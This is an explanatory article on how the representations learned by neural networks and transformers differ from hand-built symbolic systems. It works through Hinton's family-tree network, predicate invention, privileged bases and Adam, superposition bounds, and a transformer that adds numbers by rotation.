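# How the internal representations that large models learn differ from hand-designed symbolic systems

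## Symbols chosen by designers and vectors shaped by training

In artificial intelligence, a representation is an internal state that carries information about something and that the system uses in later processing. In the field's early decades, programmers mostly wrote representations by hand. They decided which objects and relations a program would deal with, named them, and wrote rules for combining the names. Large neural networks, including the language models behind current chatbots, acquire their representations through training, which adjusts up to many billions of numbers until the network performs its task well. The resulting internal states can carry information about things that nobody listed beforehand.

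Three questions about such a state are easy to confuse: whether somebody specified it in advance, whether the network uses it, and whether it corresponds to a concept people already have. A variable that no programmer specified may still correspond to a familiar concept, such as the difference between parents and children, as an example from 1986 will show.

### A family in symbols

Take a small family in which Penelope is the mother of Victoria, and Victoria and James are the parents of Colin. A programmer could write this down as a rule base:

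```
mother(penelope, victoria).
mother(victoria, colin).
father(james, colin).

parent(A,B) :- mother(A,B).
parent(A,B) :- father(A,B).
grandparent(A,B) :- parent(A,C), parent(C,B).
```

The top three lines are facts and the rest are rules. Capital letters are variables, ":-" means "if", and a comma between conditions means "and". Predicates are names that stand for relations or properties, such as `mother` and `parent`. To check whether Penelope is a grandparent of Colin, an interpreter (the program that runs the rules) substitutes `penelope` for A and `colin` for B in the last rule, then looks for a C that satisfies both conditions. It finds `victoria` by applying the rule that mothers are parents to the first fact. Applying the same rule to the second fact satisfies the other condition and completes the proof. The interpreter can then add `grandparent(penelope, colin)`, an expression that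 the author never wrote.

At every step, the interpreter is comparing symbols. If somebody replaced `mother` with `r17` on every line, it would derive the same conclusions about grandparents. Whatever connects the symbol to actual mothers has to come from outside the file, and explaining that connection is the symbol grounding problem. A semantic network represents the same information in a diagram, with a node for each person and labelled arrows for the relations, and a program finds grandparents by following two parental arrows in a row. In both forms, the designer fixes the vocabulary. The rule base cannot express that Colin is tall until someone adds a predicate for height, and even a hand-built knowledge base as large as Cyc has the same limitation.

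Newell and Simon describe the general class to which such programs belong in their 1975 Turing Award lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*. A physical symbol system contains symbols, which are physical patterns, and expressions, which consist of tokens (occurrences of symbols) in some physical relation, such as standing next to each other. The two occurrences of `victoria` above are two tokens of one symbol. The system also has processes that create, modify, copy and destroy expressions. An expression designates an object if the system, given the expression, can affect the object or behave in ways that depend on it. The system can interpret an expression if the expression designates a process that the system can carry out. Newell and Simon also require that a symbol may designate any expression, that expressions persist until a process changes or deletes them, and that the system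 can hold an essentially unbounded number of expressions. The six lines about Colin's family fall well short of this definition, but a general-purpose programming language such as Lisp comes very close.

Newell and Simon proposed the physical symbol system hypothesis: "A physical symbol system has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action." By "necessary" they mean that any system with general intelligence will prove, on analysis, to be a physical symbol system. By "sufficient" they mean that any large enough physical symbol system can be organised to show such intelligence. They call the hypothesis empirical and say it could be false. A neural network that behaves intelligently would refute the necessity claim only if someone analysed it and found no symbol system in it. The definition of a physical symbol system doesn't specify who must create the symbols, so it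 covers those a program introduced for itself as well as those a programmer typed in.

### What a language model computes, and what training asks of it

Most current language models are transformers, neural networks that process text through a stack of layers. A tokeniser first cuts the text into pieces from a fixed list, mostly words and fragments of words, and replaces each piece with its number on the list. Language-model researchers call these pieces tokens, which is what the word means from here on. At this stage the representation is still discrete, and a token's number is as arbitrary as `r17`.

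The network then looks up a list of numbers, a vector, for each token. This vector is the token's embedding, and it is the starting state of the residual stream: the vector that a transformer keeps at each position in the text and that every layer reads from and adds to. A layer has two parts. Its attention part brings in information from earlier positions, and its MLP part (a small network in its own right) works on one position at a time. If x is the vector at some position when the layer begins, the layer computes

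x′ = x + Attention(x, and the vectors at earlier positions)

x″ = x′ + MLP(x′)

and x″ is the input to the next layer. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025), following Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describes the residual stream as a communication channel that components at different layers share. Since each step is an addition, the vector after the last layer equals the embedding plus the sum of everything that the attention and MLP parts contributed on the way. *Curved Inference* (2025) accordingly treats the successive vectors at a position as a path through the space of possible vectors. The vector that a network computes at one layer for one position is an activation. For the word "bank" the path starts at the same point in every sentence, and it can end in quite different places depending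 on whether the sentence is about rivers or loans.

At the end of the stack the network converts the final vector into one score for every token on the list, and the scores into probabilities for the next token. Training uses text in which the next token is already there to compare with:

loss = − Σ log p(actual next token | tokens so far)

*Predicate Renaming via Large Language Models* (Gentili, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) describes training as the continuous adjustment of parameters to maximise the likelihood of the next tokens. In the text "Penelope is Colin's grandmother", the loss at the position of "Colin's" depends only on the probability the model gave to the next token. The formula contains tokens and their order, but it has no term for kinship, sex, grammatical subject or truth, and it doesn't specify what any number inside the network should stand for.

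Designers choose much of the model, including the list of tokens, the length of the vectors, the number of layers and the training text, but they don't specify what the activations represent. An internal state that separates grandmothers from grandfathers would help the model predict "she" two sentences later, so training may produce one. Researchers have to examine the trained model to find out whether it did. Companies usually train a chatbot further, for instance on people's ratings of its answers, but these ratings also score the network's output and don't label its internal states.

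### Hinton's family trees

Hinton (1986), in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, showed how training shapes vectors in a network small enough to inspect weight by weight. He drew two family trees, one English and one Italian, with twelve people in each and the same shape, so that every English person has an Italian counterpart. Twelve relation terms (father, mother, husband, wife, son, daughter, uncle, aunt, brother, sister, nephew, niece) give 104 facts of the form (person 1, relation, person 2). The network had to produce person 2 from the other two terms.

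The input layer had 24 units for people and 12 for relations, and each fact switched on one unit in each group. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986) call a scheme with one computing element per entity a local representation. Under such a code all pairs of people are equally similar, so Colin is no closer to his sister Charlotte than to Roberto in the other tree. Hinton chose this code because it removes every cue that might have suggested the right features. The 24 person units fed a group of 6 units, and the 12 relation units fed another group of 6. Both groups fed a central layer of 12, which fed a layer of 6, which fed 24 output units, one per person. The task doesn't specify values for the hidden units, which are those between input and output. Because only one person unit is on at a time, its six outgoing weights determine the activity of the six hidden units it feeds, and those six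 numbers represent the person as an embedding represents a token.

Hinton trained the network by back-propagation, which calculates how each weight affects the output error and then adjusts every weight slightly to reduce that error. After 1,500 sweeps through 100 of the 104 facts, the network got all 100 right. He looked at the weights into the six person units. Unit 1 mainly distinguished English from Italian people, and most of the other units ignored that distinction, so English and Italian counterparts had very similar patterns. Unit 2 encoded generation, with intermediate activity for the middle one. Unit 6 encoded the person's branch of the family. None of these variables appears in the input or output codes.

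None of the six person units encoded sex, which almost any human author would have included. Hinton attributes this to the twelve relation terms, each of which already determines the sex of person 2. In (Colin, sister, ?), the word "sister" establishes that the answer is female, and Colin's own sex adds nothing. One of the six relation units was entirely devoted to predicting the sex of person 2. Hinton thinks a term like "spouse" would have created more pressure to encode the sex of person 1. Training thus produced features suited to this particular set of questions rather than a general inventory of what matters about relatives.

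Part of the evidence that the network used these variables comes from its answers on four facts that Hinton had held back from training. A method that relied on direct correlations between input and output units would do badly on these facts, because the correct answer had never appeared in training with that person 1, whereas other answers had. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, the better-known account of the same network, report correct answers on all four. Hinton's own paper reports two runs from different random starting weights, with four correct answers in one and three in the other. These results are encouraging, but they are very little data. Paccanaro and Hinton, in *Learning hierarchical structures with Linear Relational Embedding*, later claimed better generalisation on family relations than any earlier published method.

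The sizes of the weights are also evidence that the network uses the features its units encode. After each update, Hinton shrank every weight by 0.2%, so a weight stayed large only if it kept reducing the error, and its final size indicates how useful it was. This evidence is less direct than an experiment that alters unit 2 and checks whether the answers change generation. The clear pattern also comes from a network trained partly to be interpretable, since Hinton added the shrinkage to make the weights easier to read. Without the shrinkage, 573 sweeps were enough to bring the error close to zero.

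Hinton supplied the words "generation", "nationality" and "branch" when he read the weights. To avoid what he called awkward questions about whether a network really understands what "old" means, he proposed describing a unit by the set of people for whom it is active. Each unit then divides the people into two groups, and learning becomes a search for helpful divisions. The answers to the three questions from the beginning are that nobody specified unit 2 as a generation unit, the network very probably used it as one, and people already knew the concept.

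### Who chose the vocabulary, and in what format

The rule base and the network for Colin's family differ in two ways. A designer chose the vocabulary of the rule base, while the network learned during training what its hidden units would represent. The rule base is also discrete, with each fact either present or absent, while the hidden units hold continuous values. Neither difference implies the other, though people tend to treat them as a single contrast between "symbolic" and "neural" systems.

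Inductive logic programming, a branch of machine learning that learns logical rules from examples, produces learned symbols. The learner receives background facts, positive examples and negative examples, and searches for rules that, together with the background, imply as many of the positive examples and as few of the negative ones as possible. Cropper and Dumančić (2020), in *Inductive Logic Programming At 30*, explain predicate invention with the example of a learner that must define `grandparent` when its background contains only `mother` and `father`. It can write four rules, one for each combination of mother and father, with a total of twelve atomic formulas. A system capable of predicate invention can find a shorter program by introducing a new predicate, with the placeholder name `inv`, and giving it two rules, one for mothers and one for fathers. A single rule for `grandparent`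 then applies `inv` twice in a row.

The program has seven formulas and matches the hand-written rules, with `inv` in place of `parent`. The relation `inv` was in neither the examples nor the background; the system introduced it because it makes the program smaller. Cropper and Morel (2021), in *Predicate Invention by Learning From Failures*, liken such steps to Galileo's invention of acceleration. Hinton had similarly compared his network to scientists who must find categories such as "acid" and "salt" before they can state any laws.

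Vectors can also be specified by hand. Hinton remarks that many earlier demonstrations of sensible generalisation in neural networks depended on the experimenter choosing similar patterns of activity for similar concepts. A designer could give Colin one coordinate for nationality, one for generation and one for branch of the family, and choose the numbers. Colin would then be represented by a point in a continuous space whose axes the designer had named before any learning began.

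| | A designer chose the vocabulary | Learning chose the vocabulary |
|---|---|---|
| **Discrete structure** | The rule base with `mother`, `father` and `parent` | The invented predicate `inv` |
| **Continuous vector** | Hand-specified coordinates for nationality, generation and branch | The hidden units of Hinton's network; the activations of a transformer |

The table's columns overlap. Some systems for predicate invention require the user to declare in advance that a new predicate will relate one person to another, which Cropper and Dumančić say "rather defeats the point". Others search only among rule shapes that the user has specified. Hinton decided to use six person units and to give people and relations separate groups of units. A transformer fits more than one row, since it has a fixed list of discrete tokens at both ends and learned vectors in between.

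The table helps to trace particular properties to their source. Learned vectors arrive without names, but the learned symbol `inv` has no meaningful name either, so the lack of names comes from learning and not from the vector format. Gentili and colleagues treat it as a practical obstacle for anyone who has to read or debug a learned program, and they propose asking a large language model to suggest names. `inv` and Hinton's unit 2 differ in how exactly one can say what they stand for. Two rules define `inv` and decide every case. Unit 2 has a set of weights and a range of activity, and Hinton concedes in a footnote that units with intermediate levels leave borderline cases. This imprecision comes from the format. Defenders of the classical view doubt, on grounds of systematicity, that vectors can do the combining that rules do with symbols. That is also a question about format, and the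 fact that training produced the vectors does not answer it.

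## Bases, feature directions and superposition

Hinton interpreted his network one unit at a time, and several of the six person units encoded something he could name. There is less reason to expect this to work on a transformer's residual stream, because a single number in that vector may mean nothing on its own, and the network may encode more variables than the vector has numbers.

### Bases and overcomplete sets

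Suppose a designer represents each person by two numbers, one for nationality (1 for English, −1 for Italian) and one for generation (1 for the oldest, −1 for the youngest). Colin, who is English and in the youngest generation, is the vector (1, −1). This vector is 1 times the nationality direction e₁ = (1, 0) plus −1 times the generation direction e₂ = (0, 1). Every vector in the plane can be written as a weighted sum of e₁ and e₂ in exactly one way, so e₁ and e₂ form a basis.

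A second designer could use the basis p = (1, 1) and q = (1, −1) instead. Colin's vector equals q, so his coordinates in this basis are (0, 1). The change of basis alters both of his coordinates but not the vector itself. Renaming `mother` as `r17` in the rule base was a similar change, except that a renamed predicate still corresponds to one old predicate, whereas a new axis can be a combination of all the old axes.

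Together, the four vectors e₁, e₂, p and q still span the plane, but there are more of them than the plane has dimensions. They therefore form an overcomplete set, and a vector can be written as a combination of them in more than one way. Colin's vector can be written as q, as e₁ − e₂, or as ½q + ½(e₁ − e₂). Someone who prefers combinations of few vectors will choose q, but that preference is an extra assumption that Colin's two numbers don't support.

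Language model researchers often refer to "the model's basis" or, as in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026), an "over-complete basis". They usually mean the directions along which a model encodes its features, which are variables that the model itself encodes and uses. If there are more of these directions than dimensions, they are not strictly a basis. With a true basis, the activation alone determines how much of each feature is present. Reading the features from an overcomplete set requires a further assumption, typically that only a few are active at once.

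### Where the axes matter

A basis is privileged if the architecture or the training process treats it differently from its rotations. The MLP part of a transformer layer has a privileged basis because it applies a nonlinear function to each coordinate, called a neuron, separately. The simplest such function is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate the plane by 45 degrees, the same vector becomes (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) again. The choice of axes therefore affects what the network computes. A privileged basis gives a reason to look at neurons one by one, but it doesn't guarantee that each will match a feature.

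No elementwise function acts on the residual stream. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) point out in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* that every layer reads from it and writes to it through matrices. If one rotated everything the layers write and built the opposite rotation into every matrix that reads, the network would compute the same function with different coordinates. If the axes are arbitrary, a feature should be spread over all d coordinates, with about 1/√d of its size in each.

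In real models, the axes of the residual stream don't look arbitrary. Tim Dettmers reported that a few residual-stream coordinates in large transformers take values up to 20 times larger than any other. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah found the same kind of outlier in a model of 200 million parameters, where 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates exceeded 6 in absolute value in a typical layer. They also measured kurtosis, which describes how heavy the tails of a distribution are. If the axes were arbitrary, the coordinates of an activation should look like draws from a bell curve, which has a kurtosis of 3. The model's kurtosis was far higher, but it fell to almost exactly 3 when they randomly rotated the same activations.

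They then tested possible causes of the outliers. Layer normalisation, which rescales the vector before each part of a layer reads it, normally treats coordinates slightly differently. They replaced it with a version that doesn't, but the outliers remained. Rounding error in computer arithmetic was another candidate, but rotating a finished model barely changed its loss. Next, they inserted one fixed random rotation between the residual stream and all the layers, and trained the model from scratch. The heavy tails now appeared in the coordinates in which the layers computed, and not in the stream. When each read and write had its own rotation, the tails nearly vanished everywhere. Both models performed as well as the original, so a transformer can do without these special axes.

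That left the optimiser, the rule that uses gradients (the directions in which the loss changes fastest) to update the weights. Plain gradient descent moves the weights along the gradient, so a rotated model takes rotated steps and ends up as a rotated copy. Adam, which is widely used for transformers, also divides each weight's step by the recent size of that weight's own gradient, so on its first step it moves every weight by about the same amount. If the gradient is (2, 1), Adam moves in the direction (1, 1). If the axes were rotated so that the gradient lay along one of them, Adam would move along the gradient.

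In 2023, Adam was only suspected of causing the outliers, because other causes had been ruled out. Later work makes the case much stronger. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) introduces OrthoAdam, a version of Adam that tracks its gradient statistics in a rotated basis, and this nearly eliminates the outliers. *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer*, a post on the forum LessWrong, presents the point as an experiment. If a network's parameters are rotated before training and rotated back afterward, gradient descent produces the same model as it would have without the rotation, but Adam produces a different one.

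*Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024) reports that Adam trains worse when the parameter space is randomly rotated, and that the harm grows as the rotation mixes parameters more widely. This is consistent with the finding that rotated transformers train equally well, because that earlier experiment rotated the activations passed between layers, while Adam still worked on each weight in its usual coordinates.

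Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, classifies optimisers by whether rotating the coordinates can change the function they learn, in models where two matrices matter only through their product. It can under Adam, RMSProp, Lion and Adafactor, but not under gradient descent, Muon or Shampoo. As with ReLU, the order of operations matters, because squaring a gradient entry by entry and then rotating it gives a different result from rotating first. Singh also trained pairs of transformers that computed the same function at the start but differed by a rotation inside each attention head. Under Adam, the two models diverged at the first step. By the end of training, the matrices that determine their attention scores were 56% apart by a standard measure of relative distance, so a choice of coordinates that had no effect on the initial function changed the learned one.

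The architecture gives the residual stream no special axes, but training with Adam can create some. Outliers show that some axes are special, but not what the large values represent, if anything. This evidence is therefore far from showing that individual coordinates stand for features.

### Claims that depend on the coordinates

The freedom to change coordinates also limits the conclusions that measurements on activations can support. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) use this freedom to build a test in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*. Some changes to a network's parameters alter its internal vectors but leave its output the same for every input. If such a change also alters a measured quantity, that quantity is a property of a particular parameterization and can't support a claim about the function the network computes.

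How much an attention head takes from an earlier position depends on the dot product of a query vector from the current position and a key vector from the earlier one, which is calculated by multiplying them coordinate by coordinate and adding up the products. Doubling the first coordinate of every query and halving the first coordinate of every key leaves all these scores the same but changes the angles between keys. For example, the keys (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at right angles, so their cosine is 0, but halving their first coordinates gives (0.5, 1) and (0.5, −1), whose cosine is −0.6. Many models use RoPE, a way of encoding positions that rules out some of these changes but still allows different pairs of coordinates to be stretched by different factors.

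KeyDiff saves memory by discarding stored keys according to their cosine similarity, so two sets of parameters that compute the same function could lead it to discard different tokens. Yao and colleagues object to the geometric explanation of why KeyDiff works, though they don't dispute that it does. They propose instead measuring how much the attention scores would change, on average, if one key replaced another. That quantity is the same for both sets of parameters.

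Researchers store displacements and probes in the same format, but the two transform differently when the coordinates change. A displacement v is a vector added to an activation to change the model's behaviour, while a probe w is a vector whose dot product with an activation h gives a reading. If an invertible matrix A changes the coordinates, so that h becomes Ah, then v must become Av, and w must become A⁻ᵀw (the transpose of the inverse of A, times w) to give the same readings.

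Suppose the probe v and the displacement w are both (1, 1), and the activation h is (3, 1), so the probe reads 3 + 1 = 4. If we double the first coordinate of the activation space, h becomes (6, 1) and w becomes (2, 1), while v must become (0.5, 1) to still read 4. The cosine between v and w falls from 1 to 0.8. Whether the direction that the probe reads matches the direction that we add therefore depends on how we choose to measure angles.

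How serious a problem this is depends on which changes of coordinates we have to allow. The table lists some of the quantities that Yao and colleagues discuss.

| Changes of coordinates allowed | Quantities that stay the same |
|---|---|
| Rotations, reflections and shifts | Distances; the length of an added vector; the reconstruction error of a learned dictionary |
| The above, with uniform rescaling | Cosines and angles between directions; which activations are nearest neighbours |
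| Any invertible linear map, with shifts | The number of dimensions that centred activations occupy; whether one subspace contains another |

Each row also keeps everything in the rows below it. Rescaling queries and keys doesn't affect the residual stream, and rotating the stream preserves angles, so neither changes the cosine between two residual-stream directions. A claim that coordinate 512 encodes grammatical number would no longer hold after the rotation.

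Training produces one particular set of weights, and the geometry of those weights is a fact about the trained model. Yao and colleagues accept this, but argue that the fact concerns those weights and the procedure that produced them, so anyone who wants to generalise has to show that the geometry is stable across random seeds and training runs. Singh's diverging twins suggest that this stability can't be assumed. Someone who only wants to steer one model doesn't seem to need that stability, since the effect of a displacement computed and applied in the same coordinates doesn't depend on whether other runs share the geometry.

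Stating the assumptions that researchers already make can clarify a dispute. This answers the other objection, that all this merely renames those assumptions. Two researchers who disagree about whether unrelated concepts lie at right angles may be using different definitions of a right angle. Once they state their definitions, they can argue about which one the model justifies.

### More features than dimensions

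If features are directions, a vector can hold only as many features at right angles to one another as it has dimensions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* that a small network can learn to encode more features than there are dimensions by using directions that overlap. They call this superposition.

Their network squeezes n numbers into d and tries to recover them. The input x is a list of n features, and the network computes h = Wx, where column Wᵢ of the matrix W is the direction for feature i. It then reads the features back with the same matrix:

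x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Entry (i, j) of WᵀW is the dot product of Wᵢ and Wⱼ, which is how strongly feature j disturbs the reading of feature i. The bias b shifts each reading up or down before ReLU removes the negative ones. The training loss is

loss = Σ over inputs Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i, a weight that the experimenters chose. They also chose the sparsity S. Each feature is zero with probability S and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The features here are specified in advance, which is what makes the result clear: the experimenters knew what was in the input and could check how the network stored it.

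With 20 features of declining importance and 5 dimensions, a model without ReLU always kept the 5 most important features and dropped the rest. The model with ReLU did the same when the features were dense. As the features became sparser, it began to store more than 5, at first by putting pairs of features in exactly opposite directions and later by using other arrangements.

With five equally important features in two dimensions, each active 5% of the time, the network arranges the feature directions as a regular pentagon, 72 degrees apart. If each direction has length 1 and an active feature has the value 1, the dot product of that feature's vector with another feature's direction is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 0.31 at 72 degrees and −0.81 at 144 degrees.

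| Active features | Readings of features 1 to 5 before the bias | After a bias of −0.31 and ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31 | 0.69, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.19, 0.62, 0.19, −0.50, −0.50 | 0, 0.31, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.31, 1.31, −0.50, −1.62, −0.50 | 1.00, 1.00, 0, 0, 0 |

When only feature 1 is active, its two neighbours each give a false reading of 0.31. ReLU removes the negative readings, and the bias removes these positive ones. The bias also lowers the true reading to 0.69, and trained networks compensate by making the vectors somewhat longer. A length of about 1.2 with a bias of about −0.45 restores the true reading to 1, but a feature with the value 0.5 then reads only 0.28.

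The scheme fails when features 1 and 3 are both active. The readout is 0.19 for each of them and 0.62 for feature 2, which is absent. The bias makes the error worse by removing the two real features and leaving the false one. A better way of reading the vector wouldn't fix this, because W₁ + W₃ is 0.62 times W₂, so the network's internal vector is the same as if feature 2 alone had been active at that strength.

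Sparsity determines how often two or more features are active together. If each of the five features is active 5% of the time, independently, this happens in about 2% of inputs. If each is active half the time, it happens in 81%. When features are sparse, the network can therefore store three extra features while making only rare errors. Without ReLU, storing them is never worthwhile, because the readings of −0.81 also count as errors.

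The pentagon has no preferred orientation, because rotating all five directions leaves WᵀW unchanged. In larger runs, with 400 features and 30 dimensions, the features formed similar regular shapes, such as triangles and tetrahedra. Elhage and colleagues suspected that this regularity was partly specific to their toy model and called it "very unclear" what generalises to real networks.

### How many features fit

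Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, give bounds for the general case. They first split the idea that a model stores features linearly into two claims. *Linear representation* means that the activation h is a sum of feature directions aᵢ, each multiplied by its feature's value zᵢ, so h = Σ zᵢaᵢ. *Linear accessibility* means that every feature has a probe vector bᵢ whose dot product with h equals zᵢ to within an error ε. Elhage and colleagues had treated linear accessibility as a benefit that comes with linear representation.

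Suppose there are n features, at most k of them active at once. If any decoding method is allowed, about k log(n/k) dimensions are enough, by a long-established result from compressed sensing (the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from few measurements). The decoder runs an optimisation procedure to find the list of feature values that fits the activation and has the smallest total size. A neuron in the next layer can't do this, because it only computes a dot product, adds a bias and applies its nonlinearity. For linear readings, Garg and colleagues prove that about k² log n dimensions are enough and that roughly (k²/log k) log(n/k) are necessary, ignoring constant factors that depend on ε.

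The factor of k² arises because interference from active features adds up. In the worst case, all the other active features push a reading the same way, so each may contribute at most ε/k. Random directions in d dimensions have dot products of around 1/√d, and making these smaller than ε/k requires d to grow with k²/ε². The factor of log n is needed to keep the dot products this small for every pair of the n directions.

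With this construction, about 5,700 dimensions are enough to represent a million features when five are active at a time and readings must be accurate to within 0.5. With twenty active, it takes about 91,000. The number of dimensions depends far more on how many features are active at once than on how many there are in total. These figures guarantee success on every combination of active features, which a language model may not need.

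The theorem concerns how the required dimension grows, and adding a bias and a ReLU doesn't improve that growth rate. This is consistent with the pentagon example, where the bias was essential for removing a false reading in one small case.

The proofs also show that accurate reading requires each probe bᵢ to be nearly at right angles to every other feature's direction aⱼ, but doesn't require the directions to be at right angles to one another. Garg and colleagues construct a case where all the directions are almost parallel to one another, all the probes are almost parallel to one another, and each feature's direction is almost at right angles to its own probe, yet every reading is still accurate. This construction needs long vectors and is impossible if all of them have a length close to 1. The dot products between probes and directions are also the quantities that stay the same under any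 invertible change of coordinates, if each kind of vector transforms as Yao and colleagues require.

### Features that occur together

The bounds cover every possible combination of k features, and the pentagon calculation assumed that features occur independently, although real features do not. In the last row of the pentagon table, neighbours 1 and 2 are both active, and the interference between them exactly cancels the bias, so both read 1.00. If these two features often occurred together, placing them side by side would be an advantage.

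Elhage and colleagues had already tried correlated features in their toy model. It preferred to store them at right angles, placed them side by side when there was no room for that, and merged them into one direction when there was less room still. Prieto and colleagues studied the question with correlations from actual text. They took the 10,000 most frequent words in a large sample of Wikipedia, leaving out words like "the", and turned each chunk of text into a list of ones and zeros recording which words appeared. They trained the same kind of network as in the toy model to compress and recover these lists. The reading of word i is

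x′ᵢ = ReLU(‖Wᵢ‖² xᵢ + Σ_{j≠i} (Wᵢ·Wⱼ) xⱼ + bᵢ)

and the sum in the middle is the interference. In the usual account it is noise. Here it was often evidence. "December" contributes to the reading of "Christmas", with which it often occurs, while the contributions of all twelve months together nearly cancel, so a text that merely lists the months doesn't set off "Christmas". The directions for the months formed a circle in calendar order, which matches how often the month names occur together in the text.

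"Beatles" is a more extreme case. The network recovered the word quite well from real text, but recovered almost nothing when "Beatles" was the only word in the input. In 81% of the test texts containing the word, the surrounding words improved its recovery. Bias and ReLU still helped by suppressing "Beatles" in texts about similar music that didn't mention the band. It is unclear whether such a network encodes "Beatles" at all or mostly encodes the words that usually appear with it. A probe that reads the word accurately from ordinary text wouldn't settle this, but testing the word in isolation would help.

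Weight decay, the steady shrinking of weights that Hinton had used to make his network readable, favours arrangements like these because they need smaller weights overall. Keeping features apart by filtering requires a direction of length about 1 for each feature, so the squared lengths add up to about the number of features. Relying on shared structure in the data requires a total of only about the number of dimensions. In the experiments, related words formed clusters when the network had 200 dimensions. The clusters weakened at 800 dimensions and came back when training included weight decay.

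Both mechanisms can operate in one network. In a version with 800 dimensions, Prieto and colleagues found that a linear decoder could recover the 522 most frequent words by their threshold, while another 4,073 needed a nonlinear decoder. They don't yet have a full mathematical account of when each mechanism dominates, and a network that compresses lists of words is much simpler than a language model. But Bricken and colleagues, and later Templeton and colleagues, have found clusters of related features in language models, which we wouldn't expect if interference were only noise, as the older view holds.

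### Polysemantic neurons

Researchers who inspect individual neurons often find some that respond to several apparently unrelated things, and they call these neurons polysemantic. Superposition is one possible explanation for polysemanticity. Either can occur without the other, although people sometimes use the words interchangeably.

Suppose a layer has two neurons and encodes two features, one along (0.8, 0.6) and the other along (0.6, 0.8). Both neurons respond to both features, so both are polysemantic. The layer has no superposition, though, because the two directions form a basis, and a change of basis recovers each feature exactly. The residual stream can have superposition without polysemantic neurons, because it can hold more features than it has dimensions, and its coordinates aren't neurons in the sense above.

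A neuron may also look polysemantic because the observer lacks the right concept. Someone who had never heard of mammals might be puzzled by a neuron that responds to bats and whales but not to birds or sharks.

Superposition can produce polysemantic neurons. Elhage and colleagues added a ReLU to the middle layer of their toy model, which gave it a privileged basis, and trained it on ten features with five neurons. When the features were dense, each neuron tended to respond to one feature. As the features became sparser, more neurons responded to several, and some networks contained both kinds of neuron.

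How to recover the features depends on the cause. If the features form a basis that is not aligned with the neurons, a single invertible matrix can separate them all. If they outnumber the dimensions, no matrix can separate them for every combination of values, so any method has to rely on only a few being active at a time. Sparse autoencoders, which are small networks trained to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large set, make this assumption.

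## In what sense the learned structures are not predefined

Hinton's unit 2 encoded generation although nobody had told the network about generations. People now make the same kind of claim about variables in much larger models. For a given variable v, the reasoning runs as follows:

1. Neither the architecture nor the training objective names v.
2. The trained model encodes v.
3. The same model, before training, does not.
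4. The model's output depends on its encoding of v.

Therefore the model learned v, and no designer specified it.

Premise 1 concerns what people wrote down before training began, so anyone with the training code can check it. Whether it holds depends on the variable. In a transformer, it is false for a token's position in the text, because designers build in a position encoding such as RoPE. It is also false for whatever the training labels record, such as the categories "cat" and "dog" in a network trained to sort photographs. Some cases in chatbots are harder to judge. If a company trained a chatbot on human ratings, and an internal state tracks how much a rater would like an answer, the training objective contains something very close to that variable.

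Premise 1 is true for kinship and grammatical number in next-token prediction because the loss has no term for either. It would have been false for generation in Hinton's network if he had included each person's generation as an input coordinate.

Premise 1 covers only the architecture and the objective, not the training data, the optimiser or the random starting weights. The main objection to the argument concerns the training data.

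Reading the code can't establish the other three premises. Premise 2 requires a method for reading v from activations or weights, tested on inputs not used to fit it. Premise 3 requires the same measurement on the network with its random starting weights, since the activations of a random network also carry information about the input. Premise 4 requires changing the encoding of v while the model runs and measuring the effect on the output, because accurate decoding doesn't show that later layers use the information.

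### A network that adds by rotating

The clearest case is addition modulo 113, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by 113, so that 100 + 20 gives 7. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest. Each number from 0 to 112 had its own input unit, as each person did in Hinton's network. The network soon memorised the training pairs, but it took around 10,000 passes through the data to get nearly all the others right. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking".

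Nanda and colleagues then worked out from the weights how the network adds. For a frequency k, let w = 2πk/113. The network turns each number into a sine and a cosine, which amounts to placing it on a circle at the angle wa. It combines the two numbers by the addition formulas from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

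It then scores each candidate answer c as cos(w(a + b − c)), which is largest when c is the correct sum, and adds up these scores over the five frequencies k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

A modulus of 5 is small enough to work through by hand. At frequency 1, neighbouring numbers are 72 degrees apart. The number 3 is at 216 degrees, with cosine −0.81 and sine −0.59, and 4 is at 288 degrees, with cosine 0.31 and sine −0.95. The formulas give −0.81 for the cosine of the sum and 0.59 for its sine. These values correspond to 144 degrees, the position of 2, which equals 3 + 4 modulo 5. The scores are cos(2π(7 − c)/5) at frequency 1 and cos(4π(7 − c)/5) at frequency 2.

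| Candidate c | Score at frequency 1 | Score at frequency 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.50 |
| 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.50 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.50 |
| 4 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.50 |

The cosines are the same as those of the pentagon in the toy model of superposition, but here the five corners are five values of one variable rather than five separate features.

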